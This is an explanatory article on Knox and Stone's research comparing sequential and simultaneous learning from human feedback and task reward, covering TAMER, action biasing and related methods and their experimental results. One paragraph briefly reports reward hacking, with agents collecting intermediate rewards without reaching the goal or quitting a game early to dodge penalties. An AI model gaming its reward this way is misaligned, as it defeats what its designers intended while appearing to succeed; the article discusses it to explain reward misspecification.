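# Sequential and simultaneous learning from human feedback and task reward

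## Human feedback, task reward and two schedules for combining them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving numerical rewards. A designer usually writes the rule that produces these rewards. A person watching the agent can also teach it, by approving or disapproving of its actions or by picking the better of two attempts. To combine the two signals, the person can finish teaching before the agent starts learning from the reward (sequential learning), or teach while the agent is learning from the reward (simultaneous learning). W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, studied both arrangements between 2010 and 2012. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they compared the two and concluded that neither is strictly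 better.

### Learning from task reward

Researchers usually write a task down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

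r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. Knox and Stone call R the MDP reward. Task reward is a plainer name for the same thing, the number that defines success at the task.

In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up, so the car has to back up the left hill first to gain momentum. In the version that *Mountain Car* documents for Gymnasium, a software library of such problems, the engine can add 0.001 to the velocity at each time step, while gravity subtracts 0.0025 on the steepest stretch. The reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top, so an attempt, or episode, that lasts 120 steps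 earns −120 before discounting. Knox and Stone used a different implementation with the same reward.

Many algorithms solve such problems by estimating Q(s, a), the total future task reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Given good estimates, the agent need only take the action with the highest Q. Knox and Stone used an algorithm of this family, SARSA(λ). The name spells out the data behind each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After every step the algorithm moves its old estimate a small fraction α of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next:

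Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The λ refers to eligibility traces, a fading record of recent states and actions that lets one surprising outcome correct many earlier estimates at once. SARSA(λ) takes them from TD(λ), a method for predicting returns. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015), TD(λ) uses them to speed up learning. The agent also occasionally takes a random action, because otherwise it might never try anything better than what it already does.

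In its first episode of mountain car, this algorithm receives the same reward of −1 for backing up the left hill, which is a helpful move, as for pushing in vain against the right hill. All rewards are identical until the car reaches the hilltop, and even then the updates still have to propagate information about the goal back through a long chain of earlier steps.

### Two complementary signals

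*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) starts from this weakness of task reward and illustrates it with chess. A typical reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so a brilliant move and a blunder in the middle of the game both earn 0. The reward is sparse because informative values are rare, and delayed because they come long after the moves that earned them.

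Human feedback mostly avoids both problems. A trainer who watches the car roll backwards up the left hill understands what the run-up is for and can approve of it within a second, so the judgement already takes the long-term effect into account. A trainer may press the button only occasionally, but each press separates good behaviour from bad. However, trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and Stone describe task reward as "poor yet flawless" and human feedback as rich in information "yet flawed".

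Knox and Stone call the task reward "flawless" because it is correct by definition: the reward function and the transition probabilities together determine which policies are optimal in the MDP. But the reward function may still fail to capture what the designer wanted. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe cases where this happened, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and others that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. It is hard to see how the reward could be wrong in mountain car, where the whole task is to get up the hill quickly, but assuming that the reward is correct is much less safe for a household robot.

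### TAMER: learning from approval alone

Before combining the two signals, Knox and Stone (2009) built an agent that ignores task reward. They called the method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. TAMER treats each signal as a label on what the agent has just done and uses regression to fit a function Ĥ(s, a) to the labels. Ĥ predicts the feedback that action a would receive in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ in its current state.

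The difficulty is working out which action the trainer meant. In Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second, trainers could judge each placement separately. In mountain car a new action came about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a signal referred to something that had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each recent time step receives credit equal to the probability that it was the target. A step that lies wholly inside the window gets 0.15/0.4, or 0.375, and three or four steps share the whole. The update then runs as follows. Let f be the list of numerical features that describes a state and action, let w be the weights of a linear model, so that Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a), and let c be the credit for each recent step. When a signal h arrives,

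F = Σ c f,  error = h − w · F,  w ← w + α × error × F

A moment without a signal causes no update, since the trainer may have looked away or may simply be satisfied.

A SARSA(λ) agent adds up expected rewards far into the future, while a TAMER agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval, Ĥ, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered long-term consequences. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, distinguish methods that treat feedback as a reward to be summed over time from methods such as TAMER that treat it as something closer to a Q-value. Because a TAMER agent only compares actions, Ĥ has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, but it need not match the trainer's signals in size. Its size does matter when a designer adds it to Q, which in mountain car is a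 count of time steps.

TAMER also needs little deliberate exploration. If the agent keeps doing something bad, a good trainer keeps disapproving until the agent predicts better feedback for another action and tries that instead. This works only for actions whose value the trainer knows.

Nineteen people trained mountain-car agents and nine trained Tetris agents. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. In mountain car, each person trained three agents for twenty episodes each, and Knox and Stone discarded the first agent as practice. They compared the rest with two SARSA(λ) agents, one tuned to do well over three episodes and the other over twenty. On average, the TAMER agents beat the three-episode SARSA(λ) agent throughout. They beat the twenty-episode agent for the first five episodes and then performed about as well as it did. Results varied a good deal between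 trainers. Agents trained by the five best trainers stayed ahead of both SARSA(λ) agents, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode agent.

The differences are larger in Tetris. By their third game the TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines per game, whereas Knox and Stone could get SARSA(λ) to only about 30, after hundreds of games. But in other researchers' work, methods that search directly over policies, without estimating Q, had reached roughly 350,000 and 590,000 lines after thousands of games. The TAMER agents could not have reached those scores because they learned only from human feedback, and most trainers stopped giving it by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could train the agent to play any better.

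Knox and Stone's usual summary is that TAMER agents learn faster at first but level off lower than agents that learn from task reward. The early advantage is well supported on both tasks, but the evidence for the lower plateau is less consistent. In Tetris, TAMER levels off far below the methods other than SARSA(λ). In mountain car, the averages were equal after five episodes, and twenty episodes are too few to show where either kind of agent levels off. In 2010, Knox and Stone claimed the lower plateau only for "some cases". Still, the pattern was clear enough to suggest using human feedback for a fast start and task reward for long-term refinement, a combination they called TAMER+RL.

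### What the two schedules require

In sequential learning, the agent finishes learning from human feedback before it starts learning from task reward. In Knox and Stone's 2010 experiments, two people each trained a TAMER agent, producing two Ĥ functions. A new SARSA(λ) agent then learned mountain car with help from one or the other. Ĥ no longer changed, but it continued to influence the agent. The schedule determines when the teaching stops, and the designer decides separately how and for how long the teaching affects behaviour afterwards.

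In simultaneous learning, the agent learns from task reward throughout, and the trainer can give feedback at any time. For the 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone gave the trainer a button that started and stopped training. While training was off, the trainer could watch without changing Ĥ. The agent kept updating Q either way. In some mountain-car runs, training began with the first episode, and in others it began only after the agent had learned alone for 20 episodes.

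Both kinds of run count as simultaneous, even those where the person taught at the very start, because the agent enters its first episode with no Ĥ and learns Q from the same steps on which the trainer is commenting. A sequential agent instead enters its first episode of task-reward learning with a complete Ĥ, after the trainer has finished. Knox and Stone also included performance during the training episodes when they scored the simultaneous agents, but left it out for the sequential ones. For that reason among others, the published scores are not a direct comparison of the schedules, and Knox and Stone said that they did not aim to compare them quantitatively.

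The choice between sequential and simultaneous learning is easily confused with whether people give their feedback in a single batch or keep giving it as the agent changes. A TAMER trainer responds to the agent's latest behaviour throughout the session, but the schedule is still sequential if learning from task reward starts only afterwards. Feedback may also continue throughout training without any task reward to combine it with. That is the normal case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now familiar from language models, in which a model of people's judgements supplies the reward. The generic algorithm in Kaufmann and colleagues repeatedly collects judgements from people, updates the reward model and trains the policy against it. When they write that the agent usually learns the two "simultaneously", they mean the reward model and the policy. Zhang and colleagues make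 a different distinction, calling a method on-line if a trainer has to be available while the agent learns. TAMER on its own is on-line in this sense, although it uses no task reward.

The other choice is whether the agent optimises the two rewards in stages or together, and optimising them together is possible under either schedule. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built an agent for a virtual kitchen that, as Knox and Stone describe it, learned simultaneously, maximising the sum of the human reward and the task reward at every step while a person gave live feedback. One of Knox and Stone's own sequential methods also gave the agent a sum, the task reward plus a weighted Ĥ, but long after the trainer had finished. So when a developer reports having trained "jointly" on human preferences and task reward, readers can't tell from that word alone whether anyone was still giving feedback.

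### Guidance or objective

Ranking the schedules requires deciding what the feedback is for. In TAMER+RL, only the task reward defines success. Knox and Stone write that Ĥ "provides guidance but not an objective". A person who teaches the car to rock back and forth gives it a useful hint about reaching the hilltop, but the agent should eventually ignore a hint that turns out to be bad. Knox and Stone therefore required the influence of Ĥ to fade, so that the policies that were optimal without human feedback remain optimal.

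When TAMER is used alone, by contrast, there is no task reward. The trainer's approval is the objective, and a trainer who wants the car to stop halfway up the hill can teach exactly that. In the 2009 experiments, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the highest task reward and scored the agents by it, which kept the trainers' approval in line with the task reward. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same distinction between assisted reinforcement learning, where outside information helps the agent with an already defined task, and RLHF as they use the term, where the feedback defines the task. Their survey leaves out methods in which people only supplement a given objective. The agent in the virtual kitchen falls between the two categories, because human approval was one part of the total it tried to maximise.

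If human feedback is treated as guidance, task reward is the only measure of performance, and it can be totaled over the whole run or measured at the end. A schedule may improve the agent's early episodes without improving its final performance. In 2010, Knox and Stone called a method successful if it improved either total reward or final performance, compared with SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone. In 2012, they called a method fully successful only if it improved both.

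If feedback is an objective, or part of one, neither number is enough. Suppose the trainer has taught the agent to drive the car gently, and the agent then discovers that rougher driving reaches the top twenty steps sooner. Dropping the gentle driving is an improvement if feedback is only guidance, because the undiscounted return rises by 20. But if feedback is an objective, the agent has lost what the trainer was trying to teach, and the fading influence of feedback, which Knox and Stone intended, would be the flaw that caused the loss.

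## The case for teaching before task reward

An agent that learns only from task reward makes many of its worst mistakes early, and outside a simulator those mistakes can do harm. Knox and Stone gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive by crashing into road barriers and endangering pedestrians. A person who knows what good driving looks like could help the car avoid many of those mistakes. The case for sequential learning is that this person should finish teaching before the agent makes any attempt that could do harm.

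### Why finish the teaching first

Knox and Stone recommend sequential learning when the task reward is hard to simulate and comes only from potentially costly trials, but the agent can practise in simulation at almost no cost. Suppose a robot has to learn to wash dishes. A simulator might show how the arm moves without predicting which plates will break or come out dirty. A trainer can watch the simulated arm and approve or disapprove until the movements look right, and the robot handles real plates only after that. A simultaneous learner needs task reward from its first episode, so it would have to handle real plates while the trainer is still teaching it the basics.

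A finished Ĥ is a fixed function, so a designer can also copy it into any number of agents without calling the trainer back. Knox and Stone's 2010 experiment depended on this. Two training sessions supplied the guidance for eight methods, each with two sets of learning parameters and at least 30 runs. Even counting only the best setting of each method, that makes 960 runs, or 480,000 episodes. In their simultaneous experiments of 2012, every run needed its own session with the trainer, about 8 minutes for mountain car and 15 for cart pole, so they did only 12 runs on each task. At 8 minutes each, 960 runs would have taken 128 hours of teaching. The saving matters most to researchers, who repeat experiments many times, but a manufacturer with a thousand identical robots would also benefit.

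The designer can also inspect a finished Ĥ before relying on it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Ĥ has a fixed policy, so the designer can watch it and discard Ĥ if the agent behaves badly. Knox and Stone had functions from 19 trainers and could choose which ones to use. In simultaneous learning, Ĥ affects the agent's behaviour before anyone knows how good Ĥ will be.

Teaching first also makes it easier for the trainer to tell why the agent's behaviour changes. A TAMER agent on its own changes its behaviour only when feedback changes Ĥ. If the car stops backing up the left hill, the trainer's recent key presses must have caused it, and the trainer can correct them. When the agent also learns from task reward, the same change might come from an update to Q that the trainer can't see. Knox and Stone list steady behaviour and a quick, obvious response to the trainer among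 the things a simultaneous agent needs, because people give worse feedback to an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. They present these as design problems for simultaneous learning rather than as reasons to teach first, but teaching first mostly avoids them.

An agent taught this way can become better at the task than its teacher. Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, claims that people can teach an agent without knowing in detail how to perform the task themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) cites a test of this by Warnell and colleagues, who built a version of TAMER with a deep neural network. They compared the trainers' own scores on the task with the scores of the agents those trainers had taught, and found that the agents' performance was not limited by the trainers' skill. This is possible because it is often easier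 to judge how well a task is done than to do it. But a trainer who can no longer tell a good move from a slightly better one can't teach the agent anything more, and most of the Tetris trainers had reached that point by their fifth game. After that, the agent needs task reward to improve.

### Eight ways to use a finished Ĥ

After the trainer leaves, Ĥ(s, a) still gives a number for every state and action, and the designer has to decide where in the learning algorithm to use it. In 2010, Knox and Stone tried eight possibilities with SARSA(λ). They required the influence of Ĥ to fade, and they wanted methods that would work with any kind of model for Ĥ and Q. They kept the SARSA(λ) parameters that worked best without human help instead of retuning them for each method, which gave plain SARSA(λ) an advantage in the comparison.

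Four of the eight methods did well, and in 2012 Knox and Stone gave them names. In the formulas, β is the influence weight.

- **Reward shaping** changes the reward from which the agent learns: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
- **Q augmentation** replaces Q with Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its estimates.
- **Action biasing** uses the same sum only for choosing. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), and then updates Q as if Ĥ did not exist.
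- **Control sharing** takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) with probability min(β, 1). Otherwise SARSA(λ) chooses as usual.

In 2010, Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after every episode in all of these except Q augmentation. At that rate β halves about every 34 episodes, and after 400 episodes only 0.03% of it remains. Q augmentation kept a constant weight, but the influence of βĤ can still fade because the updates also use Q′. If βĤ makes an action look 5 points too good, repeated updates can lower Q for that action until the sum of Q and βĤ is about right.

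The other four methods were less successful. One gave SARSA(λ) the value of Ĥ as an extra feature of each state and action and let the algorithm learn how much to use it. Another initially trained Q to approximate a constant times Ĥ, using 100,000 random state-action pairs. A third gave the agent an additional action, "do whatever has the highest Ĥ", with a starting value that the designer set. The fourth used Ĥ to score each state, with φ(s) = max Ĥ(s, a) over all actions a, and rewarded the agent for moving to a state with a higher score.

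Action biasing and control sharing both leave the reward and the update rule unchanged, so the agent still learns the real consequences of its actions. At each step, control sharing either follows Ĥ completely or ignores it, whereas under action biasing a small difference in Ĥ can change the agent's choice only when the decision is already close, provided that β is not too large. Neither technique requires the advice to come from a person. Bianchi and colleagues had already used the action-biasing rule with programmed heuristics, and Fernández and Veloso had used the equivalent of control sharing to reuse a policy from an earlier task.

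### The mountain-car experiment

Knox and Stone tested all eight methods on mountain car, at the time the only task on which both TAMER and an algorithm like SARSA(λ) had worked well. They used two Ĥ functions, one from the best of the 19 trainers by total task reward and one from a trainer near the middle. Both functions had values between −1 and 1. For each method with an adjustable constant, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the one that earned the most total reward. Each run lasted 500 episodes, and final performance was the average over the last 100.

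Knox and Stone also prepared two versions of SARSA(λ), each tuned for total reward over 500 episodes. One started with every Q-value at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step subtracts a point. The other started pessimistically, with every Q-value near −120, because they had observed that a good policy could reach the hilltop from anywhere within roughly 120 steps. On its own, SARSA(λ) earned more reward with the optimistic start, so they used that version as the baseline. Almost all the combined methods did better with the pessimistic start, and the table gives those results.

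| Method | Does a schedule reduce the influence of Ĥ? | Total task reward compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Yes | Highest of the eight, with both Ĥ functions |
| Control sharing | Yes | Second highest |
| Reward shaping | Yes | Higher |
| Q augmentation | No | Higher |
| Training Q on Ĥ at the start | No | Not consistently higher |
| Scoring states by Ĥ | No | Slightly higher with the best Ĥ, otherwise little effect |
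| Extra action | No | Higher with the best Ĥ, much lower with the middling one |
| Ĥ as an extra feature | No | Lower |

A combined method should beat both SARSA(λ) and a fixed policy that follows Ĥ and ignores task reward. With the middling Ĥ, several combined methods beat the fixed policy in both total reward and final performance. With the best Ĥ, they still had better final performance, but only action biasing and control sharing also earned more total reward. An agent trained by a very good teacher performs well from its first episode, so any learning that disturbs its behaviour reduces reward before it can increase it. The scores exclude the teaching episodes, so both the combined methods and the fixed policy had a head start over SARSA(λ) in total reward.

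The head start does not explain the difference in final performance. To see whether SARSA(λ) would catch up, Knox and Stone ran it alone for 1,000 episodes, ten times with each start. Over the last 100 episodes it averaged −102.8 with the optimistic start and −98.8 with the pessimistic one. Nearly all the pessimistic methods that had beaten it after 500 episodes also beat these averages. Under action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, β was tiny by episode 500, so the improvement must have been in Q. Early guidance had led the agent to behave better, and its estimates still reflected that experience.

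Knox and Stone concluded that the combination reached levels SARSA(λ) could not reach in twice the time, "and possibly ever". The "possibly ever" is doubtful because they had tuned SARSA(λ) for total reward over 500 episodes, which favours fast learning. Parameters chosen for the best final level might have closed some of the gap.

### Why some methods failed

Three of the four worst methods changed the Q model before learning began, by giving it different initial weights, an extra feature or an extra action. Knox and Stone suggest that these methods did badly because they had chosen the step size and other parameters for the original model, and those values may not have suited the changed one. Their rule against retuning made successes more convincing, but these failures are hard to interpret because one of the methods might have done better with its own parameters.

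The extra feature probably had a further problem. SARSA(λ) represented Q as a weighted sum of features, most of which respond only to a small range of positions and velocities, so what the agent learns at the bottom of the valley has little effect on its estimates near the top. But Ĥ has a value everywhere, so adjusting its weight changed the agent's estimates across the whole task. Algorithms of this type often learn poorly with such features.

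Scoring states by Ĥ failed for a different reason. Trainers had told the agent which action to take in each state, and most states have some action that deserves approval. The best action may have an Ĥ of about 1 both for a car stalled at the bottom and for a car near the hilltop, and the score would then not distinguish the two states. Knox and Stone add that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which never compares states.

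They also noticed that the methods with a slowly decaying weight did well, while the worst four had no decaying weight. The experiment can't separate any benefit of reducing the weight gradually from the damage done by altering the model, because three of those four were also the only three methods that altered it. Q augmentation altered nothing at the start and succeeded without a schedule.

Knox and Stone found a clearer explanation for why the starting values matter by examining how Q changed step by step in the first few episodes. Suppose Ĥ leads the car to back up the left hill, and the car then reaches the top in 100 steps. If all Q-values started at 0, the estimate for accelerating left falls towards −100, while the estimate for accelerating right, which the agent has not tried, stays at 0. Following good advice has therefore made the advised action look worse than the alternative,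 and the agent can only correct this by trying all the actions the trainer warned against. If the values started at −120 instead, the estimate for accelerating left rises towards −100 while the untried action stays at −120, so the advised action looks better.

Optimistic starting values help SARSA(λ) when it learns without a trainer, because every untried action looks attractive and the agent soon explores them all. With a trainer's advice, the agent needs less exploration. A starting value of −120 is still optimistic for a bad policy that takes 300 steps, so the estimates for its actions fall, as they should. However, Knox and Stone could choose this value well only because they already knew how quickly a competent car finishes. A designer facing an unfamiliar task would have to guess the right starting value.

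### Action biasing in numbers

Suppose that in some state near the bottom of the valley the agent has these estimates, and that β is 2:

- accelerate right: Q = −110, Ĥ = −0.5
- accelerate left: Q = −112, Ĥ = +1

According to Q alone, accelerating right is better by two time steps. With action biasing, right has a value of −110 + 2 × (−0.5) = −111 and left has a value of −112 + 2 × 1 = −110, so the agent accelerates left, as the trainer wanted. The two values of Ĥ differ by 1.5, so the agent chooses left as long as 1.5β is greater than 2, or β is greater than about 1.33. With a decay of 0.98 per episode, β is 1.335 after 20 decays and 1.309 after 21. If Q stayed fixed, the agent would switch to accelerating right after the 21st decay.

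In practice Q changes during those episodes, because the agent accelerates left whenever it reaches this state, apart from occasional random actions, and updates its estimate each time. If backing up the hill leads to the top in 106 steps, Q for left climbs from −112 towards −106. Once it passes −110, the agent prefers left even without the bias, so the decay of β no longer matters. If the trainer was wrong and left takes 130 steps, Q for left falls and the agent abandons it before the 21st decay. The bias gives the agent time to test the trainer's advice against the task reward.

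The time it gives depends heavily on β. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) reports that 100 was the largest weight that worked for action biasing in the sequential experiments. With β = 100, the difference of 1.5 in Ĥ is worth 150 time steps, more than the length of a good episode. If Q stayed fixed, the agent would not choose to accelerate right until the 214th decay. With this β, the agent starts out following Ĥ almost completely and takes much of the run to become independent of it.

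Reward shaping treats the same numbers very differently. With β = 2, each step on which Ĥ is 1 earns −1 + 2 = +1, so the agent gains by taking more approved steps and loses by reaching the hilltop sooner. Knox and colleagues explain this by splitting what the agent learns into two parts,

Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ

where Q_R is the expected sum of future task reward and Q_Ĥ the expected sum of future weighted human feedback, both with the same discount factor. If the discount factor for the feedback is 0, only the immediate term βĤ(s, a) remains, and choosing the highest Q is then exactly action biasing. Reward shaping and action biasing are therefore close to the two ends of a scale, because most tasks have a discount factor at or near 1. Since a trainer's approval already takes the long-term effect into account, adding it up over the rest of the episode counts the same benefit again and again.

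### The second test and the choice of β

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods in a repeat of the mountain-car experiment and on a second task. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011), a workshop version of the paper, describes the software as a reimplementation. They reused the original training records, so the repeat tests whether the results hold with new code and a slightly different way of assigning credit to past actions, but not with new trainers. Both rebuilt Ĥ functions performed a little better than the originals.

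The second task was cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced upright on it and earns +1 for every step that the pole stays up. This makes it a useful contrast to mountain car, which rewards finishing quickly. Knox and Stone had only one Ĥ for cart pole, which one of them had trained. They also chose SARSA(λ) parameters that sacrificed some performance, partly to keep its policies from balancing the pole for so long that a run could not finish. This made the experiment practical but also made SARSA(λ) easier to beat.

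The stricter 2012 standard compares each method with SARSA(λ) alone and with Ĥ alone, in both total reward and final performance. Action biasing and control sharing passed all four comparisons on both tasks. Q augmentation also passed all four on cart pole, but it earned significantly less reward than either of those methods, and on mountain car it did not beat the fixed policies in total reward. Reward shaping also failed to beat the fixed policies in total reward on mountain car, and on cart pole it made no significant difference to SARSA(λ) even with its best β.

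In their 2010 experiment, Knox and Stone tried several values of β and reported the best, which someone with a real robot can't do. Comparing just four values, with 30 runs of 500 episodes for each, takes 60,000 episodes, and a designer who could run that many would have little need for a trainer to save trials. In 2012 they therefore looked at how each method performed across a range of values, how badly it did at its worst value, and whether any one value helped on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. Action biasing had earned significantly more than control sharing in 2010, but this time neither was clearly better.

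For tasks that are hard to run repeatedly, a method that tolerates a poorly chosen β is more useful than one that does slightly better at a perfect setting. The 2012 charts cover only mountain car and cart pole, so they offer limited help in choosing β for a third task. For action biasing, β converts approval into units of task reward. When Knox and Stone later needed values near the upper end of the effective range, they chose 100 for mountain car and 200 for cart pole, and a task with rewards a thousand times larger would need a correspondingly larger β. Control sharing is easier to transfer because its β is the probability that Ĥ chooses the action, capped at 1. The corresponding values were 2 for mountain car and 1 for cart pole. With a starting value of 2, Ĥ makes every choice until β decays below 1, which takes 35 episodes at the rate used in 2010.

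In these comparisons, methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and worse the more they affected the update of Q. Q augmentation does both and finished in between. Knox and Stone's main design rule is therefore to influence the choice of action while "leaving the action-value model's update unmolested". Most earlier proposals for combining human feedback with reinforcement learning had instead added the feedback to the reward. The ranking covers only four methods, one learning algorithm and two small tasks, so on its own it is weak support for a general rule. The double counting of approval gives an independent reason to expect the same result elsewhere, at least where trainers judge actions by their long-term effects.

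The three Ĥ functions in these sequential experiments came from a typical participant, the best participant and one of the researchers, so none came from a bad trainer. A company that collected feedback from the public would have to use some worse functions unless it tested each Ĥ and threw the bad ones away.

### Beyond two small simulations

A mistake in mountain car only wastes simulated time. Knox and Stone expected human teaching to help more on tasks where the agent has to explore for a long time before any reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad, can get stuck on a mediocre solution, or receives a noisy task reward. They did not test these predictions in 2010 or 2012.

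Knox and Stone report that Mohan Sridharan applied action biasing to a harder problem, keepaway, and that it improved the agent's learning. Keepaway is a simulated football exercise in which three players keep the ball from two opponents. Instead of following a fixed schedule for β, Sridharan's agent gave Ĥ more weight the more often Q and Ĥ recommended the same action. This avoids choosing a decay rate in advance, but it also reduces the trainer's influence where Q and Ĥ disagree, which is where the agent most needs correcting early in learning.

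DQN-TAMER brought the idea to deep neural networks. As *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes it, the method learns both Q and Ĥ with neural networks, adds them with separate weights when choosing an action, and reduces the weight on Ĥ over time. In training, however, a program computed the feedback from the agent's distance to the goal. Such a program is useful for varying the delay or frequency of feedback, but it does not reproduce real trainers' tendency to praise too much and change their standards. The result therefore supports the claim that action biasing works with larger models more strongly than the claim that people can provide the feedback needed to learn Ĥ.

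Replacing the teacher with a model of the teacher has spread further than the strict sequential schedule. *CueLearner* (2025) describes using a person's input directly as inefficient, and instead trains a model that imitates the teacher and can guide the agent in new situations without supervision. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on a two-phase method. While the person is present, the agent learns from feedback and task reward together, and after the person leaves, a model of the feedback continues to guide it. Because the first phase is simultaneous learning, the agent loses the protection from damaging early trials, but the second phase still saves the teacher effort by reusing Ĥ.

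Developers of robots that work alongside people often reverse this order. According to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many pre-train the robot on the task before they collect any human feedback, often by trial and error in simulation. People then adjust a policy that already works, and the robot can make its thousands of early mistakes without taking up anyone's time. These developers can simulate the task reward, which the designer in the dishwashing example could not do.

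## The case for teaching while task reward is being learned

People can also start teaching after an agent has begun to learn from task reward. Suppose a mountain-car agent has learned alone for 20 episodes. It now backs up the left hill before driving right, but it often turns round too soon and needs a second run-up. A trainer who steps in then can disapprove of only the early turn. Under a strict sequential schedule, the trainer would have had to teach the whole manoeuvre before the first episode, and would have to start again to correct any mistake that appeared later.

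Knox and Stone called this flexibility the main benefit of simultaneous learning. They expected teaching to help most near the beginning, when TAMER agents have their largest advantage over agents that learn from task reward. But they argued that teaching should help whenever the agent can still improve, and they hoped it would do little harm to an agent that already behaved optimally.

Feedback on the agent's own behaviour also has an advantage over demonstrations because the trainer can comment on the situations the agent gets into. An expert's demonstration may never reach the positions where an unskilled agent gets stuck, so it may not show the agent what to do there.

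All of this depends on someone watching when the mistake appears, and on people being able to teach an agent that keeps changing for reasons they can't see. Users of two earlier systems found such teaching hard.

### How people taught two earlier systems

According to Knox and Stone, the only earlier agent that learned simultaneously from human reward and task reward was Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen agent. It had no model of human reward like Ĥ, so it could not predict how a person would judge a step when they gave no signal.

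People did not use the reward signal as this design assumed. In a user study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people gave rewards both for what the agent had just done and to steer what it did next. Suppose a person wants the agent to pick up a bowl and rewards it as it turns to face the bowl, meaning "yes, that one". An algorithm that credits the reward to past actions learns only that turning was good. TAMER has the same weakness because it credits each signal to recent actions.

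Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to a standard learning algorithm: a channel for guidance as well as feedback, behaviour that makes the agent's learning easier to follow, and greater responsiveness to errors. In their 2006 work they modified the agent to accept guidance, and its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second user study. Thomaz (2006) adds that people quickly form a mental model of how an agent learns by watching it, and that they use praise and blame asymmetrically. An accurate mental model is harder to form when task reward is also changing the agent.

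*Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that separates the two kinds of learning into alternating sessions. It controlled five military units in battles against five enemy units in a strategy game called Wargus. In a critique session, the user watched a recorded battle, paused it, scrolled back and forth, and marked any of the available actions as good or bad. In a practice session, the agent fought ten battles on its own and then chose a policy by maximising

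J = λU − (1 − λ)L

where U is the estimated task reward of the policy and L measures how much the policy disagrees with the user's critiques. With λ = 1 the agent ignores the critiques, and with λ = 0 it ignores its practice. Judah and colleagues had found that the best λ varied widely between users, so the agent tried eleven values each time and kept the policy that did best in test battles.

Users of this combined system could give feedback only between practice sessions, so the learning was not quite simultaneous. They were still in the same position as users in simultaneous learning, because the agent changed between critiques for reasons other than their feedback. Ten people each spent an hour teaching this system and half an hour teaching a version that learned only from critiques. The extra time was for the practice sessions, which took three to seven minutes each. Judah and colleagues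 scored the results by the winning side's remaining strength, with a negative score if the agent lost.

Adding practice did not help. Nine of the ten users reached a score of 50 with the critique-only version, and six did with the combined system. Six reached 80 with critiques only, and four with the combined system. Both systems did far better than the agent did without critiques, which had reached only −7.4 on one map and 12.1 on the other after 500 battles.

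Practice looked much better when Judah and colleagues replayed recorded critiques from four users without anyone waiting. They used all of each user's critiques and gave the agent 100 practice battles. Scores for three users' agents rose from −96 to 93, from 21 to 88 and from 64 to 119, while the fourth user's agent stayed at about 160. These scores are for the best policy the agent had found so far, which makes practice look more effective, but Judah and colleagues say their conclusions also hold for its latest policy.

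The live users benefited less from practice partly because they gave the combined system less advice. Most gave the critique-only version nearly twice as much, and some preferred it because they didn't have to wait and could see the effect of a critique almost at once. After some practice sessions, the combined system returned with a poor policy that seemed to ignore the user's critiques, which users found very frustrating. Judah and colleagues partly attributed this to practice sessions that were too short. The selection rule may also have contributed, because whenever λ = 1 did best in the test battles, the agent did ignore the critiques.

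Judah and colleagues suggested letting users check in periodically instead of making them sit through practice. Knox and Stone point out that simultaneous TAMER+RL allows this. But the method relies on feedback during play, and Judah and colleagues considered their battles too fast for that, with five units acting at once. In such a task, a person needs recordings to give feedback on.

### Four requirements and a conflict

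Knox and Stone list four things that they want from a simultaneous agent:

- Its behaviour should be steady enough for people to judge.
- It should respond to the trainer quickly and obviously, which keeps the trainer engaged and helps them learn how to teach.
- A trainer who arrives midway should be able to give feedback on the policy the agent has learned from task reward, keeping the good parts and criticising the bad ones.
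- Ĥ should have more influence in situations that the trainer has taught recently, and less in situations where the teaching is older.

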